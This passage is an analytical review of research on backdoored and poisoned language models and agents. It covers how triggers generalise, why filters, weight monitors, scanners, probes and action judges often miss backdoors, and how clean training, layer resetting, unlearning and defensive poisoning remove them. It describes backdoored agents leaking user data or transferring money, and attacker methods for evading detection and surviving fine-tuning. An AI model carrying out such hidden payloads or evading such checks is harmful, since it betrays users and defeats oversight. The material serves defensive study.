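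Attackers also can't easily predict which part of a phrase a model will learn, so the trigger may not be the word they expect. When Lelle repeated the experiment with a small Llama model, the model responded to the opening word "per" instead of "RFC". Phrases that began with "per" succeeded 90% of the time on average, compared with 5% for other phrases.

Two words or prompts can be similar in meaning without having the same effect. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) activates only when a prompt is about Harry Potter and has an obsessive tone, so an ordinary question about one of the book titles would not activate it.

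*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also led backdoored models to give harmful answers. However, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, so some of these answers might have appeared without any trigger. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the other words had become triggers.

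### Different triggers can lead to the same response

Several studies from 2026 examined models' internal activity. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained models on pairs of triggers that made them comply with harmful requests. Some triggers were words or random strings, while others were writing styles or sentence structures. For each trigger t, the researchers measured the average change it caused in a layer's activity h:

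change(t) = average of [h(prompt with t) − h(prompt without t)]

Iwahana and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between the changes the two triggers caused. In early layers, the similarity varied. From the middle layers onward, it was usually 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a word paired with a style or sentence structure. Very different triggers can therefore lead to similar internal states. They caution that the similarity may partly reflect the similar answers the model was about to give.

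*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) found internal features shared by backdoors with different payloads. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once. Five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoored versions of Qwen3. The researchers then altered these features to test whether they affected behaviour. Suppressing one made a backdoor that gave unsafe advice 79% less successful, and strengthening another produced unsafe advice on 78% of prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Neither feature came from an analysis of that backdoor. The effects were weaker for some other backdoors, including one made by editing the weights directly, so the shared features don't account for every attack.

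Backdoors within one model can also depend on each other. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) implanted eight backdoors with different triggers and payloads, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. Training Llama to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the trigger for French, while training without any triggers did not. But each trigger consisted of three rare words, so the model may have partly learned to ignore phrases of that kind.

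These results suggest that the idea of completely separate regions is too simple. A model may recognise triggers separately but use some of the same internal processes to produce the payload. Research on Gaperon, a family of French-English models with deliberately planted but harmless backdoors, also suggests this. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the parts of a nine-token trigger into one signal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that such triggers then partly use the components that already control the output language.

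If this account also applies to Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models, similar triggers probably strengthen each other during recognition. The distant triggers had the same payload as "James Bond", so they could have shared the steps after recognition, but they did little to make "James" work on its own. Measuring how each layer responds to "James", "Jim" and more distant words would test this.

### Why broader triggers are easier to notice

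A backdoor that also activates on incomplete or altered triggers is useful to an attacker who can't control the exact wording. For example, a filter may remove part of the phrase, or a user may mention only a surname. But such a backdoor will also produce the payload by accident more often.

Suppose a model receives 200 positive film reviews a day that mention someone called James but not James Bond. A clean model with a 20% error rate would label 40 of them negative. At the success rates measured in Llama, a model trained with only the "James Bond" trigger would label about 85 negative, and one trained with close triggers about 142. Reviews that mention a Jim or a John would often be mislabeled too. A developer who looked at the errors might soon notice the pattern.

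Sivapiromrat and colleagues don't report how often the models with close triggers fail on other names. They ran their "Tom Jerry" control on the models with unrelated triggers, so its failure rate of about 20% may underestimate the rate for models that have learned to respond to several men's names.

Broader triggers also make a backdoor easier to find through deliberate testing. Almost any RFC citation would reveal the one in Lelle's model, so a tester wouldn't need to guess the right RFC. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that recovering part of a trigger is often enough to expose a poisoned model.

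Adding negative samples, as Huang and colleagues did, would make the trigger narrower again, but the attacker would lose the tolerance that similar triggers provide.

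## Can poisoned data or a poisoned model be detected?

A developer can look for poisoning in the training data, the model's weights, its answers to test prompts, and the actions of a working agent. Someone who downloads a model's weights usually can't inspect the training data, and someone who uses a model through an online service usually can't inspect the data or the weights.

### Records of where the data came from

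A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from and every change made to it. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends protecting these records with cryptography. The supplier computes a hash of the dataset and signs it digitally. The developer recomputes the hash before training, and a mismatch means the data has changed. Anyone who later edits the data signs the new version, and entries can only be added to the record, not changed or removed, so nobody can rewrite its history unnoticed.

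If poison is found later, the provenance record helps the developer trace it to its source and find the other models trained on it. But a valid signature shows only who supplied the data and that it hasn't changed since, so a dishonest vendor can sign poisoned traces. In environment poisoning, the developer's own teacher model records the harmful action, so the provenance record would look normal.

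### Reading and filtering the data

If a share p of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of reading at least one poisoned example is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Boisvert and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned traces with 4,000 clean ones. A reviewer who reads 120 of these traces at random has about a 95% chance of reading a poisoned one, but recognising it is difficult. In Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run, one token in 620,000 was poisoned. If poisoned and clean documents were similar in length, a reviewer would have to read nearly two million of them to have the same chance.

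An automatic filter can scan a whole dataset, but it needs a sign of poisoning to look for. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* points out that inserted words can look unnatural in context, while newer triggers blend in with ordinary text. In one attack it describes, AutoBackdoor, language-model agents write trigger phrases that fit the surrounding text, and GPT-based detectors miss them.

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models (language models trained to flag unsafe text) on traces from direct poisoning and environment poisoning. The first figure in each cell is the true positive rate (the share of poisoned samples flagged), and the second is the false positive rate (the share of clean samples flagged).

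| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

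Only AprielGuard's result on the environment-poisoned web data would be very useful. Those pages contained injected instructions, which a guardrail can detect as an attack, but the directly poisoned samples contained only a harmless-looking notice followed by an ordinary call to an outside service.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data because customers in that benchmark give their addresses and card numbers. It often flagged poisoned traces for the same reason, but at the wrong turn of the conversation. The researchers counted a detection only if the model flagged the right turn, which probably explains why its true positive rate was so far below its false positive rate.

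Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected at most 1% of direct poisoning and no environment poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues think the text injected in environment poisoning jailbroke the two models, meaning it tricked them into ignoring their task, but such a small difference is weak evidence for this.

### What is left after filtering

Suppose a developer runs GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the 200 environment-poisoned τ-Bench traces and deletes those it correctly flags. It catches 20.8%, so

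200 × (1 − 0.208) ≈ 158

poisoned traces remain. In the direct-poisoning experiment, 100 were enough for a 97% attack success rate. The filter could even increase the poisoned share of the data. If it also removed 50.3% of the 3,800 clean traces, the share would rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

The paper reports that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would remain after filtering with AprielGuard. At a detection rate of 69.3%, about 381 would remain; the paper's figure corresponds to a rate of 70%. Both numbers are above the 225 samples at which attacks on WebArena first succeeded but below the 454 at which they almost always succeeded. It is therefore less clear than on τ-Bench how well the attack would work after filtering.

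These calculations assume that the developer deletes the flagged samples without reading them. Someone who read them might notice the same odd text in several and search the whole dataset for it. Even a filter with a low detection rate could then expose the attack, unless the attacker had varied the wording.

### Watching the weights

Watch the Weights, a method that Zhong and Raghunathan published in 2025, looks for signs of a backdoor in what fine-tuning changed. It subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from those afterwards,

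ΔW = W_after − W_before

and finds the few main directions that account for most of the difference. A backdoor may add a direction that matters only when the trigger is present. The method therefore runs the model on normal examples, measures how strongly its internal activity lines up with each direction, and records the usual range. It later flags any task that falls outside that range.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this method on agents with a backdoor that had survived further training on clean data. It caught every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Because it flagged every task on WebArena, its perfect detection rate there doesn't show that it can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

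Boisvert and colleagues blame the false alarms on the examples used to define the normal range. For τ-Bench, these came from a training mixture with far more general tool-calling examples than airline tasks, so the airline tasks used for testing looked abnormal. For WebArena, the examples were 10,000 traces from another dataset collected on the same websites, yet every harmless task still fell outside the normal range. Data that seems similar may therefore not be similar enough to define that range.

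Examples from the agent's actual work might reduce the false alarms, but the developer would have to know that none of them contained the trigger. The method also requires the weights from before the suspect training, which someone who downloads a poisoned model may not have.

### Why ordinary tests miss an unknown trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to type it by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are over 10²² possible five-token strings.

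Standard benchmarks don't help much either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks differed by no more than roughly 2.5% from that of models fine-tuned without poison. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered these scores, while those that made the model speak negatively raised them. The researchers suggest treating such shifts as a warning sign, but they measured the shifts against matching clean models, which a developer checking a downloaded model usually doesn't have.

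### Reconstructing the trigger from what the model remembers

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models leaked poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than clean examples.

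The scanner first gives the model only the markup that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text, repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word. It then groups similar outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring. Finally, it breaks these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and tries each piece in front of a few simple questions.

Each candidate x receives a score averaged over these questions:

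L(x) = average of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is the attention that the question's tokens give to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. It is low for a trigger because the model tends to process the trigger separately. H measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next words and includes penalties for empty or repetitive answers. It falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls when the trigger makes that answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance between the three, and a low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

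The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to output a fixed hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings or other candidates scored better. The false alarm rate remains uncertain because so few clean models were tested. A scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 13 tests.

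A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain date. The scanner detected five and recovered much or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found a different string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

### Limits of the scanner

The search doesn't require knowing the payload, but the final step needs a way to recognise a change in behaviour. The researchers compared the model's answers with each other to detect the fixed sentence, and used a security tool to detect insecure code. Detecting an agent's harmful tool call would need another test. The scanner's simple questions might not trigger one, because they give the model no tool to call and no task to do.

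*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's summary of its own research, says that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is a fixed response, and should be one part of a broader defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner doesn't inspect an agent's external memory and can't certify a large frontier model, because it was tested only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

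Triggers based on a topic may not leak in the same way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the memorisation idea on its backdoor for obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own scoring method ranked that text second, between two results that were essentially meaningless numbers. The test covered one model and didn't use the complete scanner, but it suggests that a developer may find little evidence of a trigger that isn't a fixed string.

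### Testing many possible triggers

Hughes and colleagues compared two ways of finding a backdoor's trigger. They assumed that the developer has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The first method uses gradients to search for text that produces the unwanted behaviour. None of the three versions tested recovered a planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, which are texts that make a model do what it would otherwise refuse.

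The second method tries words one by one. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each into about 150 test prompts, and ranked them by attack success rate. This takes around 3.6 million answers per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

The test was easier than a real search because the trigger was already on the list and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. They also claim in the abstract that this method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which is too strong. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking did not distinguish the trigger from them. In other cases, the trigger ranked as low as 345th.

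To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how a candidate c affects the connection between the input and the weights. Let B be the strength of the model's internal signal for refusing, x the input and θ the weights. They calculated

σ₁ = largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

σ₁ measures how strongly changes in the input alter the effect of the weights on refusal. A trigger seems to bypass the refusal process, so σ₁ drops. Keeping only effective candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most false positives and retained nearly all the planted triggers. For backdoors that changed the tone of answers, the researchers replaced the refusal signal with one for that behaviour.

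### Probes of the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, a linear probe computes

score = w · h

and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose w by comparing the activity in two sets of examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests in which such probes reached an AUROC above 99% on models with deliberately planted backdoors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% would be no better than guessing. Some of these probes worked even though the examples used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

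Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer is unlikely to have. This is a serious problem when a developer checks a model before release, because a probe has nothing to detect if no test contains the trigger. It matters less for a probe that monitors a deployed agent, since the attacker or an ordinary user will eventually supply the trigger.

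A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If its threshold lets through 99% of normal requests, and the agent receives 10,000 normal requests a day, the detector would raise 100 false alarms daily.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the response. The result suggests that triggers leave a recognisable trace in a model, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could find an unknown trigger, because the researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them.

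An attacker may try to hide this trace. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to keep their internal activity on clean prompts close to that of the original model. Excluding the 8-billion-weight models, which this training badly damaged, the negative-tone backdoor still worked in about 68% of triggered tests. For the backdoor that removed refusals, average success fell to about 9%, from 39% in matching models without this constraint. Hiding a backdoor this way therefore makes it less effective, though the loss may be small for some payloads.

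Another idea is to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger, which *From Poisoned to Aware* does with reinforcement learning. The developer would still have to test the answer, because the model can output a trigger that doesn't exist.

### Which methods assume a single trigger?

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and Hughes and colleagues say that it assumes a single phrase placed before every prompt. The scanner groups the recurring strings and keeps only the largest group, so it might discard one trigger if a model had two very different ones. Finding either trigger would be enough to reject the model, but it wouldn't show that the model had no other backdoors.

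Trying tokens one at a time can find several triggers that each work alone, but would miss a composite trigger whose parts have no effect separately. The image detectors that look for one shortcut fail when several triggers have different targets. Probes and Watch the Weights don't search for a trigger, so they don't depend on there being only one, but Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights only on agents with a single trigger.

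A trigger may also have no fixed wording. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues suggest treating triggers as a class of patterns instead of a single string. One ToxScreen model was trained on various names for Joe Biden, but it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of tests. A search could find this backdoor without finding the original trigger. Another type of model spoke negatively of Elon Musk whenever he came up. Hughes and colleagues consider this their hardest backdoor to detect because a developer has to guess that Musk is the target before testing for it.

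Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the developer already knows the payload and looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it. They then compared these changes with known features to infer what the trigger might be. The method worked for simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

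### Judging an agent's actions

While an agent is running, another model can check each action before it is carried out. The checking model only has to recognise the payload, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues first tried two small guardrail models, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, on the agent's observations and actions, but these models did little to stop the attacks. They then used three versions of GPT-5 as judges. The table again gives the true positive rate first and the false positive rate second.

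| Judge | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.09% / 0.00% | 87.50% / 59.32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.00% / 0.00% | 0.00% / 89.19% |
| GPT-5 | 29.09% / 0.00% | 23.08% / 34.29% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on WebArena, but on τ-Bench it missed every attack and flagged 89% of harmless behaviour. GPT-5 nano was the only judge that flagged attacks more often than harmless behaviour on τ-Bench, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless behaviour, which would make it hardly usable in a real service. The full GPT-5 missed most attacks on both benchmarks, so the strongest model isn't necessarily the best judge. The τ-Bench rates may come from few cases. For example, 3 detections out of 13 would give a rate of 23.08%.

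The researchers attribute the difference between the benchmarks to context. On WebArena, the payload sends the user's goal to an unfamiliar server, which rarely helps complete a task on a website. A τ-Bench agent routinely handles names, addresses and payment details, so a judge has to compare each call with the customer's request and all the agent's earlier actions. Checking every action with a large model is also expensive.

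Developers can also limit the damage from backdoors they haven't detected by restricting an agent's permissions and requiring a person to confirm risky actions.

### What official guidance asks of developers

The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the information sheet on data security in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the sheet. Besides signed records, the sheet asks organisations to check datasets for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting them. It also advises them to consider requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. Because this certificate covers only known problems, a supplier can honestly sign one for data with an undiscovered backdoor.

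OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns that backdoors can be hard to test for. It advises developers to track where data comes from, vet vendors, keep old versions of datasets, filter out anomalies and have testers attack the model. These steps make poisoning harder and help developers investigate it, but the entry gives no detection rates.

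OWASP also recommends monitoring the training loss, a measure of the model's error during training. This may reveal crude poisoning, but a few hundred backdoor examples could have little effect on the average loss over a large dataset, especially once the model has learned them. It suggests keeping information from users in a searchable database instead of training on it, though the agent then needs protection against memory and retrieval poisoning.

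## Can a backdoor be removed after training?

A developer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may have spent a lot of money training it. Another option is to keep training it on clean data and hope the backdoor fades.

### Why clean data often has little effect

Let d again be the score of the shopping agent's leak minus the score of its ordinary action, and p the probability of a leak. Every training example that records the ordinary action pushes d down, in proportion to p:

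push on d = −p

When the trigger is on the page, the backdoored agent will almost certainly leak the address, so p is close to 1 and the push is strong. On a page without the trigger, p is already close to 0, so the push is tiny and affects the weights that respond to the trigger only as a side effect.

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors more than others. Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model to German, but Wang and colleagues' agent backdoors still worked at least 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a similar disagreement in older research, with some researchers finding that aggressive fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor and others finding that fine-tuning alone may not stop a sophisticated one. Attackers can also prepare for further training. The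 paper cites 2026 work by Cui and colleagues, who designed poisoned data whose gradients point in similar directions to those of ordinary tasks, so that the backdoor persists through later fine-tuning.

### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues put backdoored language models through standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

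A likely reason is that adversarial training can supply the same kind of data as an attacker's counterexamples. Testers who don't know the trigger may find prompts that only resemble it. Training the model to behave well on those prompts teaches it to produce the payload only when the real trigger appears. The model then passes more safety tests, but the backdoor still works.

### Fine-tuning a backdoored base model

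Boisvert and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning on agents backdoored to leak a user's data. In their scenario, a developer unknowingly downloads a backdoored base model and trains it for a new job. For τ-Bench, they took a model they had poisoned on retail tasks and trained it to serve airline customers. The clean data consisted of 70 airline traces and 930 to 4,930 general examples of tool use.

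For WebArena, the clean data was the same public collection used to make the poisoned dataset. Each poisoned step was a copy of a clean one, so the clean data included the same web pages with the correct actions.

After this training, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and 100% of the time on WebArena. Task success rose at first, so a developer would have thought the training was going well.

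However, these backdoors were unusually strong. The researchers used poisoning rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, although their earlier experiment needed only 100 traces, or 2.5%. Heavier poisoning also helped the backdoor carry over to new tasks. When they tested 7-billion-parameter retail agents on airline tasks without further training, the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time with 5% poisoning and 98.1% with 50%. They didn't test whether a backdoor made with 100 traces would survive the clean fine-tuning.

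The clean training on τ-Bench was also gentle, with a tenth of the learning rate used for poisoning and two passes through the data instead of five. In another test, Boisvert and colleagues restored the higher learning rate but trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. The attack success rate was still 100% after training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples. Longer or more aggressive training of the whole model might have worked better on τ-Bench. Gentle training is less of a concern for WebArena, where the researchers trained the whole model at a higher learning rate.

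### Which layers did the poisoning change?

A developer can try to replace the poisoned weights instead of training over them. Sivapiromrat and colleagues did this with the Llama model they had trained on "James Bond" and two similar triggers.

A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. An attention layer lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. An MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, then processes each token's list of numbers separately. If h is that list, an MLP layer in Llama computes

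MLP(h) = W_down [f(W_gate h) × (W_up h)]

Each W is a table of weights. W_gate and W_up each turn h into a longer list of numbers, and the function f mostly suppresses the negative numbers in W_gate's list. The layer then multiplies the two lists number by number, and W_down converts the result back to the length of h. The layer can respond to a particular pattern, such as the signal for "Bond" after "James", by adding something that makes the attacker's label more likely.

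The researchers compared a clean model with the poisoned one, table by table. They measured the distance between two sets of weights, w and v, as

distance = √[(w₁ − v₁)² + (w₂ − v₂)² + …]

The embeddings had the largest distance, 1.56, followed by tables from the early MLP layers at about 1.1. The attention layers changed less. Sivapiromrat and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised the triggers mainly in the MLP layers.

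This comparison is weak evidence because the distance grows with the number of weights. The embeddings contain about 16 times as many weights as a single MLP table, so their distance would have been four times as large if every weight had changed by the same amount. It was only 1.4 times as large, so the average embedding weight changed less than the average weight in the MLP table.

The paper also reports cosine similarities between 1.002 and 1.158, and the researchers infer from them that poisoning changed the size of the weights more than their direction. But a cosine can't be greater than 1. Rounding errors might explain 1.002, but these figures can't be plain cosine similarities, so they don't support the inference.

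### Resetting and retraining those layers

The retraining experiment is better evidence. Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset selected layers to their values from before the poisoned fine-tuning, then trained them for ten passes through the same dataset without the poison.

| Layers reset and retrained | Share of the model's weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embeddings only | 12.26% | 86.61% |
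| Late MLP layers (7 to 27) | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| Early MLP layers (0 to 20) | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLP layers | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| Embeddings and all MLP layers | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| The whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

Even a clean model gives the attacker's label about 20% of the time by mistake, so at 22.56% the backdoor is essentially gone. Retraining the embeddings and all MLP layers worked almost as well. Retraining only the MLP layers left the triggers able to change about 5% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right, assuming an ordinary mistake rate of 22.56%.

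The early and late sets both include layers 7 to 20, so the gap between their results comes from the first seven layers and the last seven. This suggests that the first seven matter more to the backdoor.

The attention layers kept their poisoned weights in all the partial tests, yet the backdoor almost disappeared. Attention may still play a part in backdoors. Bouger and colleagues cite a study in which switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, suppressed a backdoor. Both results make sense if the attention heads pass on the trigger's signal and the MLP layers help turn it into the payload, since breaking either step would stop the attack.

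### Is selective retraining efficient?

Sivapiromrat and colleagues retrained 66% to 78% of the weights in the versions of their method that worked well, although they describe the method as removing the backdoor with minimal retraining. Retraining about half of the weights left a substantial part of the backdoor in place. Leaving some weights fixed saves memory and some computation, but the model still has to process every training example in full.

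The method also requires the original weights and a clean version of the dataset. A developer who has both can fine-tune the original model again, which gave the lowest attack success rate. Someone who downloads a poisoned model may have neither, and even the model's developer may not know which examples to remove from the dataset.

Clean training did not properly repair the model unless the researchers first reset the weights. They suspect that without the reset, the weights stayed close to the values they had reached during poisoned training.

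### Unlearning a known trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can target the backdoor more directly through unlearning, which trains the model on examples that contain the trigger but show the correct behaviour. For the shopping agent, these would be traces in which the page contains the two-word description and the agent only buys the oranges. Because the backdoored agent is likely to leak on these pages, each example pushes strongly against leaking.

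Bouger and colleagues found that about 200 passages of text containing the trigger were generally enough to disable the targeted backdoor. They trained backdoored models for 20 updates on batches of 1,024 passages, inserting the trigger into 1% of the passages and leaving the normal continuation after it. A control run with the same number of updates but no triggers left the backdoors in Llama working.

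A backdoor is hard to remove because the developer usually doesn't know the trigger and can't reliably find it by searching. Several research groups have therefore tried to remove unknown backdoors by planting one of their own and making the model unlearn it.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests this idea on an agent based on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. The defender first trains a known backdoor, B, into a model that already contains the attacker's unknown backdoor, A. The researchers call this step defensive poisoning. The defender then makes the model unlearn B, hoping that this also removes A.

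In one example, a backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain range of network addresses. The researchers then added a second backdoor by training the agent to leak a file whenever a request was in formal language. Next, they trained it to handle formal requests normally. When they tested the original address range again, the agent no longer started the transfer.

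A real defender would give B a harmless payload. In the experiments, B's payload came from the same list of harmful actions as A's, but B always had a different trigger and payload from A because a defender wouldn't know A's trigger or payload.

The researchers ran 115 such experiments. B failed to install in 15 of them. In the other 100, they could check how defensive poisoning alone had affected A.

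| Outcome for A | What A's trigger does after the defender installs B | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | It almost never sets off A's action, and the agent mostly stops recognising it | 56 |
| Rerouting | The agent still recognises it but almost never carries out A's action | 19 |
| Partial survival | It sets off A's action less reliably than before | 10 |
| Persistence | It still sets off A's action in at least half of the tests | 15 |

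The last column shows counts, which are also percentages because exactly 100 experiments remained. The paper's abstract reports erasure of about 56% "across 115 experiments", but 56 out of 115 is 49%.

### What rerouting means

In just 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger set off B's payload in at least half of the tests. In many of the others, the agent recognised A's trigger but did neither harmful action, so the term "rerouted" can be misleading.

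In six of those eight cases, the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, and the agent had learned to write the same phrase for both. If B's payload were harmless, rerouting would itself be a useful defence, because the attacker's trigger would set off that payload.

The count of erased backdoors also included some that had been rerouted. The agent no longer announced A's trigger but still carried out B's action when that trigger appeared. A test for A's action alone would have counted these cases as complete successes.

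### Which backdoors persisted?

Backdoor A never persisted when backdoor B's trigger was of the same type. When the types differed, neither the trigger type nor the payload reliably predicted whether A persisted. A defender who doesn't know A's trigger type could install several backdoors with different types of trigger, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

The traces used to plant A also seem to affect whether it survives. The researchers replanted five backdoors that had persisted strongly, this time using traces from a different teacher model. Both sets of traces installed the backdoors perfectly. After defensive poisoning, the original five still worked in 54% to 77% of triggered tests, but four of the five new versions disappeared. Five cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that an attacker could try several teachers and keep the most durable backdoor.

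### How much did the unlearning add?

The paper reports that unlearning B erased almost all the backdoors that had survived defensive poisoning. In the 40 runs with detailed results, B's own action disappeared in 37 and remained in 1% to 2% of tests in the other three. A's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 runs.

However, the 40 runs include a disproportionate number of backdoors that hadn't persisted after the first step. The figure of 35 is therefore weaker evidence of how well unlearning removes persistent backdoors than it seems.

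The researchers also didn't compare the procedure with the same amount of clean training. Half of the traces used to install B were normal, so the extra fine-tuning, rather than B, may have caused some of the erasure. Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that clean fine-tuning alone would erase much less, although they tested different models and tasks.

Defensive poisoning can make an agent worse at its work. In one version of the procedure, unlearning lowered task success by only about four percentage points on average. But when the researchers tested seven backdoors at different learning rates, two of the agents completed at most 4% of their ordinary tasks at the rate used for most of the study. A defender would need to check that the agent can still do ordinary tasks after unlearning.

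### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

In the poisoned traces, the agent writes a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before the harmful tool call, so the researchers could measure recognition of the trigger separately from action. They recorded how often the phrase appeared when the trigger was present and compared this recognition rate with the attack success rate.

They also trained the agent to unlearn B in two ways. The first taught it to do the user's task as if the trigger weren't there. The second taught it to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and continue with the task. All three models checked after the second kind of training still recognised B's trigger every time but no longer carried out the harmful action.

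An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten the trigger. The researchers looked for further traces of it with J-lens, a method that estimates which output words a layer's activity makes more likely. In the money-transfer example, the repaired agent responded normally, but words related to the old trigger were still among the ten that some layers promoted most.

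A trigger that the agent recognises but ignores does no immediate harm. An attacker might find it easier to attach a new payload to such a trigger later, although the researchers didn't test this. Recognition would be much harder to measure outside the laboratory, because an attacker has no reason to make the agent announce the trigger.

### Several backdoors in one agent

The researchers also installed an unrelated backdoor B in agents that already contained two, three or four backdoors. This erased 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when each agent had one. The 78 include repeats, because some backdoors were tested against more than one B. Most of the additional surviving backdoors were rerouted or worked only partly, and few kept their full strength.

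The researchers suggest that the backdoors reinforced one another. The lower rate is consistent with this, but the 78 cases aren't independent, because backdoors in the same agent went through the same training.

Unlearning had a broader effect. After the researchers unlearned only B in agents where an original backdoor had survived, the success rate of the original backdoors was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. They then tried an easier situation, in which the defender knows one of the attacker's triggers and unlearns it directly.

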